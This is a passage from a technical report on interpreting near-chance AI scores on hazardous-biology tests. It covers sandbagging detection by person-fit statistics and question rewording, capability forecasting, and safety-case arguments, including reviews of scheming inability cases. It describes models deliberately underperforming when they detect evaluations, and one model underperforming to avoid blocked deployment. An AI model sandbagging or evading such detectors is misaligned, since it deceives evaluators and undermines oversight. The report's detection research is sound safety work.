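The expected value and standard deviation are calculated for a respondent whose passes and failures follow the estimated probabilities. Such a respondent has an l_z near zero, and a strongly negative l_z means that the pattern of passes and failures is unlikely under those probabilities.

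In an invented example, a test has five easy questions and five hard ones. A model of a certain ability has an 80 percent chance of passing each easy question and a 20 percent chance of passing each hard one. The expected l is 10 × (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = −5.00, and the standard deviation is 1.75. Two models each pass five questions, so they have the same estimated ability.

| Model | Easy questions passed | Hard questions passed | l | l_z |
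|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 1 | −5.00 | 0.0 |
| Selective underperformer | 2 | 3 | −10.55 | −3.2 |

The second model's pattern is more than three standard deviations below what its ability predicts, so an evaluator would want to know which easy questions it failed and whether they share a subject.

Now suppose the ordinary model underperforms across the whole test and passes three easy questions and no hard ones. The evaluator would estimate a lower ability, which gives the model about a 53 percent chance of passing an easy question and a 7 percent chance of passing a hard one. The pattern fits those chances well, with an l_z of about +0.6, so the model looks like an honest but weaker one.

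Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 196 harmful requests, on which a model passes by refusing. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, so the models were faking caution rather than ignorance. The researchers flagged any result with an l_z of −0.87 or lower, a threshold that also flags 10 percent of ordinary models.

| Where the model changed its behaviour | Runs flagged |
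|---|---|
| Only on its weakest category of harm | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| On every request | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Comparing a model's ability with an earlier estimate for the same model detected 84 percent of the runs in which it had changed its behaviour throughout. This method requires a result from when the model was behaving normally, which an evaluator won't have for a new model. If only one model in 20 underperformed selectively, about two-thirds of the models that l_z flagged at this threshold would be false positives.

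Multiple-choice tests need a different formula, usually one that sets a minimum probability of guessing correctly. But if a model's estimated ability is so low that it has about a 25 percent chance of answering each four-option question correctly, every pattern with the same number of right answers is equally likely. At a chance score, l_z is then close to zero. Person-fit therefore provides almost no information about a model that scores at chance on the whole test.

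The l_z statistic could be more useful if the evaluator mixed the hazardous questions into a broader biology test. A model that answered difficult harmless questions correctly but failed easy hazardous ones would then have an abnormal l_z. This would show that its weakness was selective, but not that it was deliberate, because filtering hazardous text out of the training data should produce the same pattern. A normal l_z would not rule out that the model was underperforming on the whole test.

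### Exam-style and casual questions

Another approach is to ask for the same knowledge in different ways. *Same Question, Different Lies* proposes this on the assumption that a model that doesn't know something will be confused in a similar way however the question is worded. A model pretending not to know has to choose how to appear weak, and may choose differently from one wording to the next. In tests reported in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, this kind of check caught 67 percent of sandbagging cases and wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest ones.

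A simpler experiment compared models' accuracy on formal and casual versions of WMDP's biology questions. The formal version of each question looked like part of an exam, and the casual one had the loose spelling and punctuation of a chat message. The experimenter wrote both versions without the original answer options because the models tended to recognise any multiple-choice question as a test, even a casually worded one.

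Three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, answered 200 questions in each condition. With no special instruction, their accuracy was nearly the same on exam-style and casual questions. The experimenter then told the models to answer wrongly if a question seemed to come from an AI developer's pre-release tests, and correctly if it seemed to come from an ordinary user. All three models became more than 50 percentage points less accurate on the exam-style questions than on the casual ones. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large with this many questions.

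A control condition supports this interpretation. When the experimenter added a note to each casual question saying it was part of an evaluation, accuracy again fell by at least 50 points. The models had therefore mostly treated the unlabelled casual questions as real. GPT-5.2 answered those unlabelled questions as accurately as it had without any instruction to underperform.

The experiment was an easy test of the method, though, because the experimenter instructed the models to make the same distinction that the two styles were designed to reveal. The accuracy figures also exclude refusals, so part of the gap could come from models refusing different questions in the two styles.

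If a model scored near chance on the original multiple-choice test but answered many of the casual questions correctly, it would know some of the material, since the casual questions offer no options to guess from. This could be strong evidence that the model hid its knowledge on the multiple-choice test, but the evaluator would still have to rule out other reasons for the low score, such as trouble with the format. If the model did badly in both styles, it might not know the material. But it might also have recognised both versions as tests, or be hiding what it knows about dangerous biology from everyone who asks.

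## Forecasts from models that score at chance

Before they pay to train a large model, developers also use the scores of smaller ones to forecast what it will be able to do. A safety team could use such a forecast to estimate how large a model must be to answer questions about weapons. But if every small model scores about 25 percent on a four-option test, their scores contain almost no information about how large a model must be to do better.

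The usual method starts with a ladder, a series of models that share a training recipe but use increasing amounts of compute. Developers measure compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and also measure each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, so they can extrapolate it a long way. Marin's *About Delphi*, which describes an open ladder called Delphi, reports a forecast that came within 0.2 percent of the largest model's final loss. That model's training run took 300 times as much compute as the forecast.

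Forecasting a test score takes another step, from loss to accuracy. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, used this common version:

loss = A/C^α + E

accuracy = b + a/(1 + exp(−k(loss − L₀)))

C is compute, and the other letters are constants that the developer estimates from the ladder. The second formula describes an S-shaped curve, where b is about 0.25 on a four-option test, L₀ is the loss at which the rise is half complete, and k sets the steepness of the rise. If every model on the ladder scores at chance, the developer can estimate b but not k or L₀.

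### Two curves that agree until the rise

In an invented example, x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so x = 22 means 10^22 FLOPs and each step of 1 means ten times as much. Accuracy on a four-option test follows

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + exp(−2(x − m)))

where m is the point at which accuracy is halfway between 25 and 100 percent. The table compares an early rise, with m = 24.5, and a late one, with m = 27.

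| x | Early rise | Late rise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 21 | 25.1% | 25.0% |
| 22 | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| 23 | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| 24 | 45.2% | 25.2% |
| 25 | 79.8% | 26.3% |
| 26 | 96.4% | 33.9% |

The curves differ by half a percentage point at x = 22, but by x = 25 one has reached 80 percent and the other 26 percent. A developer whose largest model is at x = 22 has to tell them apart using that half point, which is less than half a standard error on a test as long as WMDP's biology section (1,273 questions). Detecting the difference four times in five would take about 47,000 questions, and even then a few shortcut questions or a slight letter bias could produce the same half point. The smaller models on the ladder hardly help, because they score even closer to chance.

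With ten times more compute, at x = 23, the early curve reaches 28.6 percent. A test of 1,273 questions would distinguish that score from chance about nine times in ten. So the developer learns which curve applies only once the rise has begun. A real forecast would be harder, because both curves in this example have the same known shape and steepness.

### Why accuracy is harder to predict than loss

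A model can improve steadily while its accuracy stays flat. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explained how this happens on multiple-choice tests. They ran five families of models on twelve tests and examined the quantities that software calculates on the way to an accuracy score:

1. the log-probability of the right answer, among everything the model could write;
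2. the probability itself;
3. the right answer's share of the total probability given to the listed options;
4. accuracy, which is 1 if the right answer has the largest share and 0 if it doesn't.

For each question, the researchers measured how closely each quantity followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, the harder school science questions, the correlation for the log-probability of the right answer was above 0.75 on about 90 percent of questions. For the right answer's share of the probability among the options, it was that high on only 40 percent, and accuracy followed compute even less closely. Converting the log-probability to a probability doesn't change the order of the models. Most of the drop in correlation begins when the calculation includes the wrong options.

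Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a four-option question. The model is right if the other three options have 0.2 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.5. To predict accuracy, a forecaster therefore has to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change on each question. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because the effect of moving probability between two wrong options depends on whether either was nearly as probable as the right one.

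Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute grew. A likely reason is that a model learning a subject's vocabulary finds all the options more plausible. A model can then triple the probability it gives the right answer and still get the question wrong, because the probability of a plausible wrong answer has tripled too. They also found that, for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The models they studied were small and are now old, but the arithmetic applies to any model scored this way.

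The resulting curves are often irregular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39 percent) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, performance fell with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising sharply. This count describes how well a simple formula fits existing models. Predicting a larger model's performance is harder, so extrapolation is probably reliable on no greater share of tasks.

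Small differences in method also altered the curves. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy changed direction in one project and rose smoothly in another. Both projects trained some of their models on the same text, but they differed in details such as the number of answer options. On another test, BoolQ, one project's results showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The other project's models covered a wider range and did show a trend, so a flat line can reflect the choice of models to train.

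Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects, so 39 percent is not a general success rate. Their results show that a developer needs evidence of predictable scaling on the particular hazardous-knowledge test, in the same format and with the same type of model. A ladder whose models all score at chance can't provide that evidence.

### Fitting only models above chance

One response is to leave out the models at chance and extrapolate from those that have begun to improve. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this in December 2025 and made the case for predicting accuracy directly from compute, without going through loss. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a formula with only two constants:

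−log(a) = B/C^β

On multiple-choice tests, a is the score corrected for guessing, calculated in the same way as the known fraction. The researchers estimated the chance level from ten very small models instead of assuming 1/k. This is a sensible precaution because a model without the relevant knowledge doesn't always score 1/k.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 1.5 percentage points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the method that first predicts loss and then uses it to predict scores. They attribute the difference to errors in the first step growing in the second.

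However, they used only models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too variable. The formula uses the logarithm of a, which is undefined at chance because a is zero. If a model scores 26 percent on 1,273 four-option questions, a is 1.3 percent, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so sampling error alone could push it below zero.

In the invented example, the early curve is 5 points above chance at about x = 23.2. Extrapolating from there by a factor of 6.7 reaches x = 24, where the true score is 45 percent. The developer would also need several models above the 5-point line to fit a curve, which shortens the warning further. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation becomes reliable only above an amount of compute that differs between tasks.

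Their results also depend on the training data. The main models trained on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. A second set, trained only on general web text, scored at chance on tests of code and mathematics. A forecaster who saw only the second set could have concluded that these abilities required much more compute, even though the main models gained them within the same range of compute. A forecaster could make the same mistake about biology if a developer adds more scientific papers to the training data of its next model.

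Magnusson and colleagues had earlier obtained much worse results from direct prediction. Two formulas that predicted accuracy directly from model size or compute missed their largest models' scores by an average of 17 and 42 points, while most formulas that predicted loss first missed by about 3. But the direct formulas had seven constants, and they were fitted to all the smaller models, including tiny ones. One formula that predicted loss first also had extra constants, and it missed by 65 points. The number of steps therefore seems to matter less than whether the available models provide enough information to estimate the constants, and models at chance provide very little.

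### Using the probability of the right answer

A forecaster can include weak models in a forecast by using a measure that changes before accuracy does, such as the average probability a model gives the right answer. In Marin's ladder, this kind of measure improves smoothly even below about 10^21 FLOPs, where accuracy stays near chance.

Magnusson and colleagues tested how useful the early signal is for choosing training data. They trained 1,050 models, with three runs from different random starting points for each combination of 25 text collections and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For each pair of collections, they used small models to predict which collection would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model.

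Ranking the collections by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters identified the better collection in about 80 percent of pairs. Ranking them by the probability that small models gave the right answer instead made predictions for several tests, including MMLU, more than 80 percent correct with only 0.01 percent of the large model's compute. The biggest gains came on two coding tests that were too hard for the small models, where accuracy identified the better collection only slightly more than half the time and probability did so about 80 percent of the time.

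On two mathematics tests, however, neither measure did much better than a coin toss, so a smoother measure doesn't always contain a useful signal. The predictions were also only about which of two collections is better. A developer can know that one collection will produce a stronger model without knowing whether that model will score 30 or 80 percent, or how much compute it would need to reach a given score.

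The probability of the right answer can also rise without the model knowing the answer. In the same experiments, the total probability of all the options predicted about as well as the probability of the right answer at small model sizes. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may reflect how much a model has been exposed to the subject. On a hazardous-biology test, a rising probability would be a useful early warning that models are becoming familiar with the field, but it would not show that they will soon prefer the right answer to the wrong ones.

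Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, get more information by using whole solutions instead of short answers. They give a model an expert solution and record how well it predicts each token. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict many of the solution's steps. The researchers calculate 80 measures from these predictions, giving extra weight to features such as rare words or places where the model is uncertain.

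Using early stages of training, the method forecast accuracy across an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of existing methods. In a separate test on 18 models, a combination of the measures ranked the models on unfamiliar tests with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. Using the method on a hazardous subject would require writing detailed expert solutions, which could be more dangerous than the multiple-choice questions and would need tighter security.

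### Borrowing from other models

A developer whose own models are all at chance can still use other developers' models to estimate the link between the probability a model assigns to the right answer and its accuracy. For Delphi, Marin forecasts that probability from the small Delphi models, then converts the forecast into accuracy using a set of outside models, including versions of Llama and Qwen. *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) also draws on existing public models and reports that 10 to 20 of them are enough to make predictions, even about abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly.

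*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses item response theory, described in the previous section, to separate each model's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Once the difficulties have been estimated from other models' results, a new model needs to answer only about 50 questions per test. Estimated ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

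This helps when small models score at chance on a test, because the developer can estimate their ability from an easier test of the same subject. If the two tests measure the same ability, the forecast also applies to the harder one. But the main version of the method predicts the average probability a model assigns to the right answer, not how often the model will choose it.

All these methods assume that new models learn in much the same way as the models they borrow information from. Data filtering can break this assumption. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model did almost as well as their unfiltered one on MMLU, but scored at chance on WMDP's biology questions with cloze scoring. A forecast based on general ability would have overestimated the filtered model's biology score. Underestimating a model is more dangerous, and could happen if a developer borrows information from models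 trained on little biology to forecast the score of one trained on a lot.

### Giving hints

The most promising recent method makes the test easier until weak models begin to succeed. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tested it on mathematics problems and on written-answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They gave each model a variable amount of help, in one of three ways:

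- Truncation puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some of its words hidden.
- Logit mixing combines the model's token scores with those of a stronger model as it writes. In the main experiment, the stronger model had seen the solution.

The researchers removed the final answers from the solutions used for truncation and masking so that models couldn't copy them. Accuracy rose smoothly as models received more help. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Delphi models scored near zero without hints until 10^22 FLOPs. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOPs upward scored above 7 percent.

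More help had much the same effect as more compute, so the researchers could fit one curve to both:

accuracy = the larger of F and L + (A − L)/(1 + exp(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

Here C is the logarithm of compute or model size, H is the amount of help, F is the score of a model that can't yet do the task, and the other letters are constants. The developer fits the formula to the scores of small models at every level of help, then sets H to zero and C to the planned model's value. The hinted scores show how steep the curve is and where it rises, which can't be estimated from unhinted scores that are all flat.

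The table compares the errors of this method with those of an ordinary curve fitted only to unhinted scores.

| Forecast | Error with hints (points) | Ordinary error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi at 10^23 FLOPs on GSM8K, from models up to 10^20 | Under 3 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 32B on competition mathematics, from the two smallest models | 3.0 | 88.2 |
| Median over all the model families and tests | 4.3 | 21 |

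The two-curve problem occurred in practice with Qwen2.5. Both small models scored near zero, so curves of almost any steepness fitted their scores. The ordinary method predicted a score close to 100 percent for a model that scored 12 percent. For Delphi, the same method's forecast was 13 points too low. Because forecasts can be too high or too low, a developer can't correct them by always adding a safety margin.

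The results are good but come from favourable conditions. The Delphi forecasts used several training runs for most model sizes. With one run per size, the average error across different sets of small models rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Delphi is also the only one of the five model families that its developers built as a ladder with a single data recipe.

Van Adrichem and colleagues excluded from their main results any family in which every model scored zero on the unhinted test, because predicting another zero would be trivial. Those cases matter to a safety team because they would show how often the method predicts a rise that doesn't come. The team may give less weight to forecasts from a method that often raises false alarms.

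Nobody has shown that hints work on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge. The researchers removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and left safety tests to future work. Hints seem best suited to problems with several steps, where a partial solution still leaves the model work to do. If a question asks for a single fact, a hint may either give the answer away or add nothing. If scores with hints rise smoothly as models get larger, the cause could be better reading, as with the filtered models that found answers in abstracts. The trend would then not show when models will know the material themselves.

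### How quickly low scores have become high ones

The history of biology tests suggests that a low score may not last. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) compared AI systems with human experts on public tests. In early 2023 the systems were below expert level on most of the tests. By June 2025 they had passed the experts and largely saturated the tests, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between strong systems. WMDP's biology and chemistry questions were among the saturated tests.

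The main exception was the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers solving practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, so a score in the twenties could indicate expert-level performance. An evaluator can't judge a low score without knowing the test's format and how well people do on it.

These results don't show how long scores usually stay at chance, because a system can score far above chance and still be well below expert level. They also track the best systems available at each date, which benefited from better data and training methods as well as more compute. But a developer planning a model for release in two years has to allow for all those changes. On most of these tests, a forecast in early 2023 that models would stay below expert level would have been wrong within about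 two years.

Ho and Berg consider poor performance on such tests a good sign that a model adds little biological risk. That conclusion is reasonable for a model whose low score reflects what it can do, but it doesn't extend to the next model or the same model after further training.

### What a near-chance score rules out

A near-chance score puts an upper bound on the tested model's current performance under that test's conditions, but it doesn't show when scores might rise. A forecaster who assumes a particular shape for the curve of scores over time can sometimes rule out a very early rise, but not a late rise or no rise at all.

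Suppose a model trained with 10^22 FLOPs scores exactly 25 percent on WMDP's biology questions. If it guesses on the questions it can't answer, the upper limit on its known fraction is 2.7 percent, as calculated earlier. If the forecaster somehow knows that accuracy follows the curve in the invented example, with a steepness of 2, then m must be at least 23.8. A model trained with ten times the compute would then score at most about 38 percent.

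If the steepness is 6 instead, m could be as low as 22.6, and the larger model could score 94 percent. The score at 10^22 FLOPs is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which steepness is right. It also sets no upper limit on m, so the larger model could still score 25 percent. To turn any of these figures into a date, the forecaster would have to predict how fast developers will increase compute and improve their methods, which the test doesn't measure.

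The gap between tests therefore matters, especially when a developer's decisions depend on whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. On the early curve in the invented example, a developer who tests after each tenfold increase in compute would see scores of 25.5, 28.6 and 45.2 percent. One who waits for a hundredfold increase would see only the first score, which is indistinguishable from guessing, and then 45.2 percent. If the true curve is steeper, even a tenfold gap could be too wide.

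## Near-chance scores as evidence in safety cases

After testing a model, a developer has to decide whether to release it. It can set out its reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies in nuclear energy, aviation and rail already write safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have expressed interest in writing them for AI models.

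A near-chance score on a hazardous-knowledge test would normally support an inability argument, the part of a safety case that claims a system cannot do the harmful thing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes inability as the lack of a capability "even absent any safeguards". If a model scores 25 percent because a filter blocked most of the questions, the score is therefore some evidence that the filter works but no evidence of inability.

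Developers have largely stopped arguing that their strongest models lack dangerous biological capabilities. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* describes how, by August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had all acknowledged that their most powerful models might have such capabilities and pointed to safeguards instead. Inability arguments remain useful for weaker models and for models whose developers have tried to remove hazardous knowledge, which are also the models most likely to score near chance.

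### The cyber template

The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues covers hacking and uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement about the system or the world. An argument explains why narrower claims support a broader one, either by splitting the broad claim into parts or by substituting a similar claim that is easier to test. Evidence supports the narrowest claims directly. If an argument assumes something, such as that a test resembles real attacks, the developer states that assumption as a separate claim. The developer also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

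The template gets from the broadest claim to a test result as follows.

1. The developer claims that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides the risk into conventional and novel attacks. Nobody can test in advance for attacks of an unknown kind, so for these the developer relies on monitoring after release and on plans to revise the safety case or withdraw the model.
2. It divides conventional attacks into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the AI model helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
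3. It substitutes tasks that it can test. These are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver looks for a string hidden in a target system. Experiments with people, or expert estimates, show what score would match an apprentice's ability.
4. It runs the exercises and claims that the model scored below that threshold in a stated set-up.
5. It claims that the evaluation brought out as much of the model's ability as the risk model requires.

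Most of the problems with near-chance scores cast doubt on the claim that testing has elicited the model's ability, which Goemans and colleagues divide in two. One part concerns ordinary elicitation failures, such as poor prompts or missing tools. To rule these out, evaluators refine the prompts, tools and further training over several rounds until the gains become small, and independent reviewers read the records. Attackers may still know better methods or have better training data, such as a government's private collection of software vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the threshold low enough to allow for the gains attackers could achieve.

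The other part concerns sandbagging, and the main evidence against it is further training on correct demonstrations. Goemans and colleagues argue that a scheming model could not resist this training without a sudden jump in capability, which developers might notice as a break in the trend from earlier models. They accept that the training could fail, for example if the demonstrations teach a method that doesn't suit the model. In 2024 they thought it very unlikely that current models could sandbag strategically. That is no longer a safe assumption, because in an experiment described earlier, a model did worse at mathematics after learning that a high score would prevent its deployment.

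The template's threshold comes from human performance. Comparing a score with chance is simpler, but it doesn't establish how much higher the score would have to be for the developer to change its conclusion.

### An inability argument from a near-chance score

Suppose a developer filters hazardous biology out of a model's training data, and the model scores 25 percent on WMDP's biology questions. The developer wants to claim that the model can't meaningfully help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The argument needs four supporting claims.

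1. The test covers knowledge that the harm requires.
2. The score reflects the model's ability.
3. The model that took the test matches the one people will use.
4. Users cannot supply what the model lacks.

The developer is arguing that the model lacks knowledge needed to cause the harm, so that knowledge doesn't have to be enough on its own to cause it. This makes a fairly easy test more useful than a very hard one. Even expert virologists score low on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a model could do badly on it and still know a great deal that would help a beginner. The cyber template avoids this problem by starting with the least sophisticated capabilities that could cause harm. A model that lacks those is unlikely to have more advanced ones.

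Even an easy test can miss the knowledge that matters. If a model scores 25 percent, the upper limit on the fraction of questions it knows the answer to is 2.7 percent, or about 34 of WMDP's biology questions, and those could include some of the most useful ones. The model could also help with something the questions leave out, such as a method that their writers didn't think of or considered too sensitive to publish.

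To show that a near-chance score reflects the model's ability, the developer has to rule out letter bias, an unsuitable format, refusals and sandbagging. Training the model on a worked answer from the same test is a useful check, because this restored the hidden performance of the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging models.

The released model can differ from the tested one. The developer might train the model further after the test, connect it to a search engine, give it a memory or let customers fine-tune it. For each change, the safety case needs either a new test or a reason why the change can't add the missing ability.

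The claim about users is the hardest to defend, because even O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. A near-chance score therefore supports at most the claim that the model can't provide the facts from memory. That may be reassuring when the user is a beginner who doesn't know which papers to look for, but much less so when the user is a trained biologist who already has the papers and wants help planning the work.

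The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If the developer is 90 percent confident in each claim and the claims are independent, the probability that all four are true is about 66 percent. The remaining 34 percent is the probability that the argument fails, not the probability that the model is dangerous, because the model could be harmless even if the argument fails.

### How much the score should change a belief

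Bayes' theorem shows how strongly a near-chance score supports inability. In an invented example, an evaluator first decides what counts as a dangerously capable model. An incapable model would score near chance with probability 0.95, and a capable one would do so with probability 0.20, because of problems such as refusals or a bad format. Before the test, the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely. After a near-chance score, the probability that the model is capable is

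(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.17

If further checks reduce a capable model's probability of a near-chance score to 0.02, the result is also 0.02. The table also gives results for two other starting points.

| Probability of capability before the test | After a near-chance score | After a near-chance score with further checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 90% | 65% | 16% |

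The bottom row describes a model that the evaluator had good reason to think was capable, such as one that trained on many biology papers and does well in neighbouring subjects. If it scores near chance and no checks were done, it is still probably capable, and the evaluator should look for a fault in the measurement. The top row is closer to the case of a model whose developer carefully filtered its training data. The same score there justifies much more confidence that the model lacks the capability, but most of that confidence comes from what the evaluator already knew about the training.

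The checks worth running depend on what makes up the 0.20 probability that a capable model scores near chance. Suppose that 0.08 comes from letter bias or an unsuitable format, 0.06 from refusals, 0.03 from sandbagging, and 0.03 from a test that misses the relevant knowledge. Fixing the format and removing the refusals would leave 0.06, so with even starting odds, the probability that the model is capable would be 6 percent. Getting down to 2 percent would also require evidence on sandbagging and on the test's coverage. More questions of the same kind would not fix any of these problems.

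A second test helps only if it can fail for different reasons than the first. If the two tests are independent, each model's probability of scoring near chance on both is the square of its probability for one, and a second near-chance score reduces the probability of capability from 17 to 4 percent. If the same filter would block both tests, the second score adds almost no evidence.

Stricter checks can also cause more of the harmless models to fail and need further testing. Additional training can raise the score of an honest, weak model, as it did for Yew, the padded model in the UK AI Security Institute's test. The probability that an incapable model scores near chance might then fall from 0.95 to 0.80. With even prior odds and the lower figure of 0.02 for capable models, a near-chance score would still leave a probability of about 2 percent that the model is capable.

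A developer can't get any of these probabilities directly from a test result. It could estimate how often its procedure misses capable models by running the whole procedure on models it knows to be capable, including some it has trained to underperform. Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to claims in future safety cases, but they use a qualitative standard for acceptable risk because they think nobody can yet evaluate numerical standards reliably. Whether 2 percent is low enough depends on how much harm a capable model could do.

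### How Google uses multiple-choice results

Google DeepMind's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks concerns models that help attackers with low to medium resources. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an earlier evaluation against this level used WMDP, three parts of LAB-Bench (a set of questions about biology research) and a virology test.

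Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) treats lower scores on such tests as "an indirect signal" that a model is less likely to help someone cause harm. It describes the tested information as "necessary, but not sufficient" for giving that help. These tests suit an inability argument if the information really is necessary and attackers can't get it elsewhere.

The evaluators shuffled the answer options, asked each question several times and reported the share of correct answers. A strong preference for one answer letter can still hide a model's knowledge when accuracy is averaged this way, as in the earlier example of rotated options. This probably matters little for a model as strong as Gemini 3 Pro.

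The multiple-choice results gave limited reassurance. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier Gemini models on LAB-Bench, and its score on the Virology Capabilities Test did not change significantly. Google nevertheless concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, and it relied on other evidence:

- In open-ended questions, the answers were generally accurate but lacked the detail and novelty that an attacker with limited resources would need.
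- Experts who tried to extract dangerous help found that the model mostly saved time compared with searching the web.
- Outside testers of chemical and biological risks found that it could save trained users time, but had minimal and sometimes negative value for less trained ones. Those who tested radiological and nuclear risks rated its potential for misuse as moderate, the second of four grades.
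- A randomised trial compared beginners doing laboratory work with help from AI models and beginners who had only the internet. The results were preliminary, and the trial used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

When Google DeepMind summarized the evidence that Gemini 3 Pro would not give attackers dangerous help, it cited these four sources and left out the multiple-choice tests. This choice is sensible because the other methods come closer to what an attacker would do with the model. But the section gives no multiple-choice score that would have changed the conclusion, so a reader can't tell whether the tests could have affected it.

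Google ran the full set of tests on a similar, earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and only limited tests on the final version, which it says was not materially more capable. A safety case needs this kind of evidence to connect the tested model to the released one, but the argument would be stronger with the results of the limited tests.

Google also changed its framework between models. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the early-warning threshold for these risks under the old version, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the threshold under the new version, which Google considers better matched to real-world harm. The new standard may well be better, but because the standard changed, the two results don't show that the newer model was less capable. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

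In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a second set of levels, called tracked capability levels. The company applied both sets in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. In late November, Argon was still the only Gemini 4 model on the company's *Model cards* page.

The Argon report devotes about five pages to assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks against the critical levels, then about a page to the tracked levels and another to "additional static evaluations". Static evaluations are usually fixed sets of questions, including multiple-choice tests. If Google uses the term that way, it now presents such tests as a supplement to its main assessment. The chapter also has a short subsection on deliberate underperformance and on whether the model recognises tests, which the corresponding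 part of the Gemini 3 Pro report lacked.

### An outside review of an inability case

Google DeepMind has also published a full inability argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend) when Google uses it internally. According to the argument, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances, such as how people oversee it). Google tested both with practical tasks and argued that the model lacked at least one.

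*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) is a critical review of DeepMind's argument that a model can't scheme. Six people each worked on the review for about a day a week over three months. DeepMind's tests were not multiple-choice, but its argument has the same form as one from a near-chance score, because both infer that a model can't do something from its failure on a set of tasks.

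The reviewers asked whether the results would be more likely if each claim were true than if it were false, as in the Bayesian example. They judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on Google's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. They reported these judgements in words rather than as probabilities because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

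They had several objections to relying on the tests:

- Google had not proved that the model wasn't sandbagging.
- The awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested.
- Google had not made clear whether the assessed system included tools, memory and other additions that the model might have in use.
- Tests of behaviour show what a model does on particular tasks, whereas the safety case claims that a dangerous ability is absent.

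The reviewers concluded that behavioural tests alone can't provide enough assurance for such a high-stakes decision. Their demand for proof that a model isn't sandbagging is too strong, since no practical test could meet it. A more realistic standard would be based on how well the tests detect sandbagging in models known to be doing it.

The objection about independence matters because Google's argument holds if the model lacks either of the two abilities. If the tests left a 17 percent chance that the model had each ability, and the two were independent, the chance that it had both would be about 3 percent. But a model hiding its abilities would probably hide both, so the chance could stay close to 17 percent.

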